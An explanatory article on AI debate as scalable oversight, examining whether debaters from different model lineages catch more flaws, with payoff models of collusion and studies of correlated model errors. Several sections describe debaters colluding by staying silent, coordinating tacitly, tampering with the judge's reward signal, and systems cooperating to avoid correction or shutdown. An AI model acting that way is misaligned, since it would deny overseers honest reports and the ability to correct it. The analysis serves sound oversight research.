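# Using AI models from different lineages as opposing debaters

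## How does AI debate work, and why are the debaters usually the same model?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know more than the people who supervise them. In most experiments since then, the two debaters have been copies of one model. The alternative is to use models from different lineages, roughly meaning different developers or training runs, in the hope that one will notice what the other misses.

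AI debate is meant to address a problem with feedback. Developers steer language models largely by having a human or machine score their answers, then training the models to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works only if the rater can tell good answers from bad ones, which can already be hard. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives the examples of a solution to a graduate-level physics problem, which takes expertise to check, and a literature review, which takes a lot of time. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a system is more capable than any human, people may be unable to judge even the justification it offers for its behaviour.

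Training then rewards whatever looks right to the rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the only rater. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Scalable oversight is the task of giving accurate feedback to a more capable system. Debate is one approach, in which a second system, as capable as the first, looks for flaws in the first system's answer and shows them to the judge.

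### One debate, step by step

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Both debaters see the question and state an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so at first the judge would choose Bob. The debaters then take turns making short statements. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge now favours Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends at a fixed limit, or earlier if a debater resigns because they see no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge then picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".

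The reward is zero-sum, which means that whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge model votes eight times. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided against it. Nobody has a definition of honesty to check against in advance, so the two could collude on consistent lies and both collect the reward.

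A debate follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, so it can be short, but it leaves out some considerations. Alice never gets to say that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and if she switches to Hawaii halfway through she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Following a single line also makes the outcome depend heavily on the opponent. If Bob had not known about expedited passport service, the traveller would have gone to Alaska because of a problem that was easy to solve.

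In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters have mostly assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they can count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Many also have both debaters write at the same time, to remove any advantage from speaking second. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used three such rounds, with at most 150 words per argument.

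### Is a lie easier to refute than to sustain?

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a liar who faces a competent opponent tends to lose, so training debaters to win also trains them to tell the truth. Proponents hope that honesty is then the best strategy in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every state where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.

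Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical, and they ran a small test of it. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. One player named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could switch digits.

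An analogy from complexity theory also supports the proposal. If both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory), whereas the same judge checking one answer directly can settle only questions in NP. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy because it assumes optimal play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and they do not expect practical machine learning to get that far.

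Experiments with language models give some support to the central claim. Khan and colleagues found that debaters persuade the judge more often when they hold the correct answer, and that this advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested a wider set of tasks and found the advantage for every debater, but it did not grow as clearly with skill. A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Buhl and colleagues write that before relying on debate, a developer would need, among other things, a protocol that prevents such arguments.

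### Two meanings of "debate", and the evidence for one of them

Much of the literature on "multi-agent debate" concerns a cooperative method in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, aiming for a better joint answer. No model is assigned a side, and there is usually no judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe these methods as round-robin discussion with majority voting and distinguish them from judged debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also calls the cooperative form "multi-agent deliberation", and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) separates the two forms by purpose, with judged debate used for oversight and cooperative debate for generating answers.

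Authors often cite evidence about cooperative debate in support of judged debate, or the reverse, which can mislead readers who are choosing debaters. A cooperative team succeeds when its final answer is right, and one member who knew the answer from the start may be enough. In judged debate with assigned sides, one debater tries to get the wrong answer accepted, and the debate succeeds when a judge who could not have found the right answer alone still picks it. If a mixed team of models outscores a team of copies, that is evidence about pooled knowledge, but at best indirect evidence that a debater from another lineage would expose a false argument to a judge.

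Experimenters usually compare judged debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer that is correct half of the time. The judge decides without hearing an opponent, though in many versions it may ask the consultant questions. Consultancy imitates ordinary feedback, where the rater hears only from the system being rated. It is probably an easy baseline to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede in their 2024 paper, because the consultant must argue for a wrong answer in half of the runs. In the runs where the consultant would have chosen its assigned answer anyway, they found that the judge was about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. Arnesen and colleagues added a stricter baseline, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither speaker has seen the other's. Double consultancy closed most of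 the gap with debate, so on their reading-comprehension task much of debate's benefit seems to come from hearing both cases, and less from rebuttal.

Whether debate helps judges depends heavily on what they can see, and the clearest gains come from experiments that hide a text from the judge. Khan and colleagues gave debaters science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Model judges answered 76% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% unaided. For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy in all nine of their tasks. Where the debaters had a hidden article, debate also beat all but the weakest judge answering alone, though judges did better still when given the article. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where nothing was hidden, weaker judges gained little or nothing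 over answering directly. Later results are also mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) gave debaters sources on COVID-19 and reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-expert model judges were only 49.2% accurate after standard debate, compared with 62.1% when the two models worked together to locate their disagreement. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped human judges but not most of the model judges.

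### Why the opponent is usually a copy

Debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute. Irving and colleagues solve this by giving both debaters the same weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. This is self-play, in which a model trains by competing against itself or recent copies of itself, and it had already produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. Self-play is appealing because the difficulty adjusts on its own. At first Alice only has to beat a weak Bob, and as either debater improves, the other faces a harder opponent.

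Using one model for both debaters also saves resources, because there is only one set of weights to store, run and train. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a single model plays both Alice and Bob under different prompts, and its turns in both roles update the same weights. A second model of similar size would need its own memory and training, and a model from another company may not come with the access needed to train it.

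Using two copies of the same model also prevents a judge's preference for one model's style from affecting the result, because both copies write in much the same way. With different models, that preference can distort the result. In 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, lower than expected from its general ability, and the researchers speculate that the judges preferred text from their own model family. Using copies does not remove every bias. A judge can still favour whichever debater appears first, so Khan and colleagues ran each judgement twice, with the order reversed the second time.

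Khan and colleagues let different models argue against each other in a tournament to rank them by persuasiveness. Because some answers are easier to defend than others, they used side-swapping, which means running a debate twice with the assigned answers exchanged. But they calculated judge accuracy, the measure that matters for oversight, only from matches between copies of the same model.

Later studies have continued to use the same model for both debaters. Rahman and colleagues used two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Carro and colleagues used two of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Elasky and colleagues list a single debater model for each of their five pairings of debater and judge. Most of what researchers know about judged debate therefore comes from debates between instances of the same model.

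The most fundamental reason for using copies is that they are equally strong, but equal strength does not strictly require a copy. Two models can be equally skilled even if they learned from different data, whereas a copy of Alice has the same gaps in knowledge as Alice.

### What counts as a different lineage

A model's lineage is its line of descent, and it has several parts:

- the pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, together with the data used in it
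- the architecture, meaning the design of the network
- the developer
- post-training, the later fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant or, here, a debater
- distillation, which is training on another model's outputs

Two models can differ in one of these and share the rest. The debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained, for example, has a mixed lineage. It began as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which a company called GradientAI fine-tuned to read much longer texts. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it again on transcripts of debates by humans and by OpenAI's GPT-4, then trained it through self-play with a version of GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The debater shares its architecture and pretraining run with Meta's original model but differs in post-training. It has a different developer and pretraining run from GPT-4, but it learned some of its debating from GPT-4's arguments.

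The debaters in cross-lineage debate vary widely in how much training they share. Two companies might each fine-tune the same open model and sell the results under different names, and both models could then easily lack a fact that was missing from the original pretraining data. Models that two developers train from scratch don't inherit gaps from a shared base model, but the developers may still have collected many of the same public web pages.

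## What could an opponent of a different lineage prevent?

When two copies of one model debate, a flaw in an argument can fail to reach the judge for three reasons:

- Neither debater sees the flaw. This is a shared blind spot.
- Both debaters see it and neither mentions it. This is collusion, and it needs no secret agreement, because each debater may simply expect the other to keep quiet.
- The debaters do object to each other's arguments, but each can predict the other so well that the objections never put either argument at risk. This is opposition in form only.

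The judge may be unable to tell why the transcript leaves out a flaw. Depending on the reason, an opponent of a different lineage could supply missing knowledge, be harder to count on to stay silent, or raise objections that the first debater had not prepared for.

### Flaws that neither debater can see

In the vacation example, suppose Alice's objection to Bali is an honest mistake because she has never learned about expedited passport service. A copy of Alice wouldn't know about it either, so it couldn't correct her. If Bob had learned from different data, he might know about the service and be able to answer the objection.

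The benefit of an opponent from a different lineage depends on how often it overlooks a flaw that the first debater has also overlooked. Suppose that each model overlooks 20% of the flaws in some kind of argument. If their oversights are independent, the opponent misses 20% of the flaws that the first debater missed and catches the other 80%. If the opponent is a copy of the first debater, it misses close to 100% of them. That figure may be somewhat lower in practice, because a model's output varies from run to run and a model told to criticise may notice a mistake that it made while writing. For two models from different developers, the figure is probably somewhere between 20% and 100%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

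A copy may be the better opponent against deliberate lies. If Alice knows that her claim is false, a copy of Alice knows it too. An opponent from another lineage may lack the fact that would expose the lie, and Alice could choose her lies to exploit such gaps. Cross-lineage debate therefore protects less against lies but more against sincere errors. Experiments that assign one debater a wrong answer mainly test resistance to lies, because a capable debater can often recognise that the answer is wrong. These experiments may therefore understate the benefit of using a different lineage.

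A different lineage also does little against an obfuscated argument if no available model can feasibly find the flaw in it.

### Opposition in form only

A debater who can predict an opponent's objections can prepare for them. Two copies of the same model are well placed to do this, because either might have written the other's next statement. Alice avoids claims that she would attack, Bob attacks in the ways Alice expects, and one model playing both parts could have written almost all of the exchange.

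This could explain why Arnesen and colleagues found only a small benefit from rebuttals between copies. But the judge may instead have made poor use of good rebuttals, or the task may have needed few of them.

Predicting an opponent's replies becomes a problem when it replaces the exchange. Bob might drop a sound objection because he foresees Alice's answer and, like her, overrates it. Where the rules allow a debater to resign, a misjudgement that the copies share can even end the debate early. An opponent with different habits might raise the objection anyway. Alice would then have to give her answer, and the judge could see whether it holds up.

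### Why zero-sum reward should rule out collusion

The standard answer to collusion is that zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other's flaws. Suppose Bob sees a flaw in Alice's argument and could convince the judge of it. Pointing it out would increase his reward, so silence is never his best reply, and mutual silence cannot be a Nash equilibrium. This holds regardless of lineage, even if Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, because only one of them can win.

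*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) summarises research on cartels, which finds that collusion is easier when a few actors meet repeatedly and can observe one another, and when the stakes are high and the mutual gains clear. Debate in training has only two actors, who meet repeatedly and read each other's every statement. This suggests that preventing collusion depends on the zero-sum reward, which is meant to remove the mutual gain.

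This protection depends on the reward staying strictly zero-sum. The essay *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns that several changes that would improve an ordinary human discussion, such as penalising both debaters when a debate ends inconclusively, would probably break it. In its example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater would speak up if confusion led to a draw, but would do better to keep quiet if it made both debaters lose.

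Less obvious changes could have the same effect. For instance, if a developer penalises each debater for long arguments, both receive smaller penalties when neither raises a complicated objection. Using debaters from different lineages does not remove this kind of incentive, because it comes from the rules.

### Goals beyond the debate, and moves that nobody tries

A debater may also have goals other than the debate reward, where a "goal" can be any tendency left by earlier training, even without a conscious plan. The post *collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that developers are training models to coordinate on coding projects too large for a single agent, and argues that this will instil cooperative drives. A model with such a drive might go easy on an opponent even when doing so lowers its reward. A debater from another developer may lack the drive if it comes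 from one developer's training, but changing the developer may not help if most of them train their models for teamwork.

In one respect, different lineages could make matters worse. A commenter on the zero-sum essay observes that reinforcement learning cannot distinguish between two goals that always coincide during training. Suppose the judge declares Alice the winner by pressing a button that sends a current through a wire. Alice might learn to want the button pressed, while Bob might learn to want no current in the wire. Throughout training, these goals are exact opposites. But if someone cuts the wire and then presses the button, both debaters get what they want, so both have a reason to persuade the judge to do this. Copies would probably have learned the same stand-in for winning, and so would remain opposed. The essay's author replies that developers have to prevent this kind of tampering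 in any powerful system, whether or not it debates.

Differences in belief raise a similar problem, and here the author agrees. If you think a sweet is chocolate and your enemy thinks it is poison, you will both be happy for you to eat it. In a debate, Alice and Bob might both encourage a confusing digression because each believes it will lead the judge to favor them. Their expected rewards then don't sum to a constant, even though their actual rewards still do. The author had assumed that the debaters were copies, which would eliminate most cases like this.

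Collusion can also survive training because neither debater departs from it. The zero-sum argument describes what the best possible debaters would do, but reinforcement learning strengthens only statements that a model actually makes and that earn reward. If neither debater ever mentions a certain kind of flaw, training never reinforces mentioning it, even though doing so would win.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a particular objection in any debate. In a run of 100,000 debates, it will probably never raise it, and using a copy of the model as its opponent only doubles that small chance. A model from another lineage might raise the objection once in a thousand debates, or about a hundred times in the run, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. This benefit doesn't depend on the second model knowing more, since both models may be able to recognise the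 flaw. A different lineage does not guarantee honest opposition, however, because repeated reward can also teach two debaters to collude.

### How much would silence have to be worth?

A small game shows how an outside goal and an opponent's lineage interact. Alice and Bob have each noticed a flaw in the other's argument, and each decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to expose it. Exposing a silent opponent pays 1, and being the silent one pays −1. If both expose, the payoffs cancel and each gets 0. If both stay silent, the debate itself is a draw, but a debater with an outside goal values that outcome at *s*. Alice's payoffs are then:

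| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | *s* | −1 |
| Alice exposes | 1 | 0 |

Let *q* be the probability that Bob stays silent. On average, exposing earns Alice *q* and silence earns her *qs* − (1 − *q*). Silence is better when *qs* − (1 − *q*) > *q*, which simplifies to *s* > 1/*q*.

With no outside goal, *s* is 0, and exposing is better for Alice than silence by exactly 1, whatever Bob is likely to do, as in the zero-sum argument. With an outside goal, silence can be better for her only if *s* is greater than 1, which means she must value the shared silence more than winning outright.

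Above that level, whether Alice stays silent depends on how confident she is that Bob will. If Bob is a copy and she expects him to stay silent with probability 0.95, the threshold is about 1.05. If he is an unfamiliar model and *q* is 0.5, the threshold is 2. If Alice values mutual silence at 1.5, she would stay silent against the copy but speak up against the unfamiliar model.

A different lineage helps mainly by lowering *q*, which has a limited effect when Alice strongly values mutual silence. If she values it at 5, *q* has to fall below 0.2 before she speaks up, so a merely unpredictable opponent is not enough. An opponent who does not share her goal is much more effective because he always exposes the flaw, so *q* is 0 and no value of *s* makes silence worthwhile.

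If both debaters value mutual silence above 1, the game has two stable outcomes, in which either both stay silent or both expose. In each, neither debater would gain by switching alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, so it matters whether models can form matching expectations without talking.

### When a copy's choice is evidence

The calculation treats *q* as fixed, so Bob is equally likely to stay silent whatever Alice decides. This is reasonable if the opponents choose independently. But if Bob is a copy of Alice, she might reason that he has the same weights and faces a symmetric situation, so if she decides to stay silent, he has probably decided the same. Her choice is evidence about his, although it does not cause it. Evidential decision theory recommends acting on this kind of evidence, while causal decision theory considers only what a choice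 causes.

Now let *r* be the probability that Bob makes the same choice as Alice. Silence earns her *rs* − (1 − *r*), because with probability *r* he is silent too. Exposing earns her 1 − *r*, because she wins only when he fails to match her. Silence is better when *s* exceeds 2(1 − *r*)/*r*. The two ways of reasoning give very different thresholds:

| Probability (*q* or *r*) | Bob's choice treated as fixed: *s* must exceed | Alice's choice treated as evidence: *s* must exceed |
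|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

For a near-perfect copy that reasons this way, an outside goal worth about a tenth of a win is enough to keep it silent. Even in the pure zero-sum case, where *s* is 0, a perfect match leaves Alice with no reason to prefer exposure or silence, because mutual exposure and mutual silence both give her a payoff of 0.

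Lineage therefore matters much more if debaters treat their own choices as evidence of what their opponent will choose. Moving from a copy with *r* = 0.95 to an opponent with *r* = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.11 to 2, compared with a rise from 1.05 to 2 in the original calculation. But a debater trained only to win might not reason this way, and a different lineage does not ensure a low *r*, because two unrelated models that analyse the game alike may expect to reach the same decision.

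### Can models coordinate without communicating?

People who cannot talk to each other often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. For example, many people pick 1, 50 or 100 when asked to match a stranger's choice of a number from 1 to 100. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 language models can do the same. They used two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, with the options in three orders.

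The score is the probability that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so choosing at random scores about 1. When asked to coordinate on the Amsterdam questions, people scored 1.85, Meta's Llama models 2.24 and Alibaba's Qwen models 1.92. The models had no special training for the task and no contact with one another.

Aharon and colleagues also report that coordination improves substantially when all the models come from one family, because their answers vary less. In their theory, two players will settle on a single option if they rank the options by the same sense of what stands out and have a way to break ties, but there may be no such option if their rankings differ. Copies of a model come as close as possible to having the same ranking. However, the experiment grouped sibling models, such as three versions of Llama 3, and did not test pairs of exact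 copies separately.

Models also seem to coordinate more through shared habits than through strategic thought. Giving OpenAI's GPT-oss models more room to reason did not reliably help them coordinate, and the larger one often wrote an elaborate rationale before choosing the first option. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number, whereas people guessing a partner's choice mostly picked 2000. A human overseer might therefore fail to predict which answer two models will both choose.

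These games are quite different from collusion in a debate, because the players wanted to match and none could gain by choosing differently. A bargaining game in the same study is slightly closer to debate. Two players separately assign valuable disks to themselves or to each other. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. Paired with recorded human choices, a GPT-oss model earned about 61 points jointly, compared with 51 for two humans, and behaved much like a strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. The model avoided conflict even where interests partly clashed. But avoiding conflict benefits both sides in this game, and a zero-sum debate is designed to prevent that shared benefit.

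Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, likewise found that isolated model instances coordinate better within an architecture than across architectures.

Models with a common base can also pass traits to one another through training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in a 2025 paper of that name. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers became fonder of owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student had different base models.

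For debate, this matters mainly when one debater is trained on text another has written. A hidden tendency to hold back could then pass between debaters that share a base model, even if a person had checked every transcript. Using different base models would probably prevent this. The result does not show that a debater can pick up such a tendency just by reading an opponent's argument.

The evidence therefore supports the assumption that *q* is higher for related models, but it does not measure *q* in a debate. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interacting AI systems, wants researchers to study how similarity between agents affects collusion.

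### Are diverse systems harder to unite?

Eric Drexler argued in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), that collusion between AI systems depends on conditions designers can control. He was responding to the view that several highly capable systems would inevitably collude against their overseers, which would make it pointless to use one to check another. He argues that collusion is easier when there are few actors, when it can succeed even if one actor defects, when the actors have similar histories and objectives, communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see each other's actions, and when they all know that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse each condition, often for ordinary practical reasons. For example, anyone who wants reliable answers already has reason to consult several different systems and have others criticise the results.

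A two-party debate meets only some of Drexler's conditions for disrupting collusion. Collusion between the debaters is fragile, as he wants, because either one can end it by speaking up. But there are only two debaters, they read each other's statements over several rounds, and both know the rules. Choosing the second debater from a different lineage makes the two less similar and may reduce their shared knowledge, but it doesn't change these other features of the debate.

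His argument is stronger for larger groups. Suppose five critics could each expose Alice's flaw, and each independently stays silent with probability 0.5. All five then stay silent with probability 1/32. If the payoffs are otherwise unchanged, mutual silence must be worth more than 32 to Alice to be worthwhile, compared with 2 against a single critic. Five copies that always decide alike would deter her no more than one copy. Diversity therefore helps more when there are more critics, and a pair of debaters gets only a small part of the benefit.

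The usual reply is that different systems may still share goals or recognise a common interest. Even with different goals, they could cooperate if both prefer some outcome to the one they would get by opposing each other. For example, both might prefer that humans not correct them or shut them down, and each could recognise that exposing the other invites closer scrutiny of both. There is room for such a bargain unless their goals are exactly opposed, and a zero-sum reward makes them opposed only within the debate.

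Drexler is arguing against the claim that diverse systems will always collude, so he only has to show that they sometimes would not. He also argued in 2022 that a capable system surrounded by systems unlike itself would correctly judge collusion to be risky. How risky it is depends on how well the system can predict the others. Present models seem to coordinate largely through shared habits, and a model from a different lineage probably has somewhat different habits, which supports Drexler's argument. But a much more capable debater might work out an unfamiliar opponent's goals and predict how it will act. In that case *q* could be high for any pair of debaters, whatever their lineages.

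## How often do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

An opponent from another developer can expose a model's blind spot only if it does not have the same one. Most of the evidence on shared mistakes comes from tests in which many models answer the same questions. Models from different developers make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, but less often than two runs of a single model do. Researchers disagree about how much more often than chance this happens, because the answer depends on how they define the rate expected by chance.

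### Why raw agreement misleads

The share of questions on which two models give the same answer is a poor measure of shared mistakes because it mostly reflects accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the questions, so they agree on at least that many. Two models with 50% accuracy would both be right on only 25%. Strong models therefore agree more often than weak ones even when their mistakes are unrelated. The measure also counts agreement on right answers, which does no harm in a debate.

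A better measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On questions with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) calculated this match rate for every pair of models on two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Both use exam-style questions on subjects such as law, economics and computer science. HELM gives four options per question and Hugging Face usually gives ten, so chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face.

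| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Match rate expected by chance | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Average match rate when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.423 |
| Added by a shared company | 0.022 | 0.066 |
| Added by a shared architecture | no data | 0.076 |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.136 | 0.050 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM matched more often than chance. The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the match rate when the others stay fixed.

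The regression suggests that changing both the company and the architecture reduces shared mistakes only moderately. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that share neither give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both get wrong, and the figure would be about 54% if they shared both. Changing both therefore removes about a third of the agreement above chance. This may understate the benefit of a truly separate lineage, because the regression has no term for a shared pretraining run, and many models on the leaderboard are other people's adaptations of a developer's base model.

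Accuracy has a larger effect on HELM, where two unusually accurate models make the same mistakes far more often than two models that only share a company. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that models are converging as they improve. They also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others and that better models may prefer those, so two models that choose the same wrong answer have not necessarily learned from the same sources.

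A company name can also be a poor guide to lineage. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other's text-only line, matched on 97%. Anyone who had paired text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3 to get an independent opponent would have got a near copy on these questions.

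### A similarity score that adjusts for accuracy

The match rate uses only a model's top choice, and it leaves out how often the two models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a broader score called CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce, and divides by the largest excess possible:

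κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

*O*, the observed agreement, is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For each question, this chance is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options.

*E* is the agreement expected from two independent models:

*E* = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1)

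Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *k* is the number of options in a question. The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second covers agreement on a wrong one, assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, 1 means complete agreement, and a negative score means that they agree less often than those independent models.

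Suppose two models are each certain of their answers and right on 60% of a set of four-option questions. *E* is then 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. If the models are both right on the same 50% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 18%, *O* is 0.68 and κ is about 0.45.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. CAPA scores were clearly higher in the more accurate groups on both benchmarks. If the trend continues, independent opponents will be hardest to find for the most accurate models, which need them most. Goel and colleagues warn of correlated failures when developers rely on AI systems to oversee one another.

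### Shared training or just hard questions?

Both studies calculate their chance baselines from the models' overall accuracy, without allowing for some questions being harder than others. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each get 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, and their errors on any given question are independent. Each model is right half of the time overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 25% of the questions. Both are actually wrong on 41%, because most of their errors are on the hard questions.

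In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much this matters by reanalysing data from both leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

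This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. These models presumably share much of their training, yet they seemed almost uncorrelated until the researchers added models from other companies. For HELM, Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether models make the same mistakes because the questions are hard or because the models share blind spots. On Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, they still found clusters that followed developers and model families, so some of the similarity there seems to come from shared origins.

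If both debaters miss a flaw, it is missing from the transcript the judge reads, whether it was hard to spot or the models had similar training data. But the cause does affect which opponent to choose. If most joint errors come from hard questions, a model from any separate lineage already provides as much independence as lineage can, and only a more capable opponent would catch more flaws. If they come from shared training, it could be worth looking for a more distantly related model.

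A related problem is that some wrong options attract nearly every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question's wrong options attract models. The study tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five runs per question. On a scale for shared mistakes where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average pair still scored about 0.14. Some of this modest excess may still come from question difficulty, because the baseline uses overall error rates to calculate the chance that both models are wrong.

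The multiple-choice format can create error patterns unrelated to knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the strongest pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letters instead of following the content. The pattern came mainly from one small model, so it is unlikely to explain the leaderboard results, but it is a good reason to look at tests without answer letters.

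### Forecasts and estimates

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and the highest was 0.82, between GPT-4o and Claude. Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, but the average was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions where this seemed likely. Spiro cites earlier research that found typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors.

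Much of the 0.77 correlation could come from the way Spiro defines an error. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, which pushes them in the same direction. If two forecasters knew nothing about questions that resolve like coin flips, and each gave probabilities around 50% with independent random variation of about 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The three models all beat a constant forecast of 50%, so this example does not describe them, but it shows that a high correlation of this kind is weak evidence of shared reasoning. The human figures are a fair comparison only if the earlier researchers calculated them in the same way on similar questions.

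Kim and colleagues also ran a test without answer options, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different companies correlated at about 0.65. Any mistake in a human rating affects the measured errors of both models being compared, so this figure is probably somewhat too high as well.

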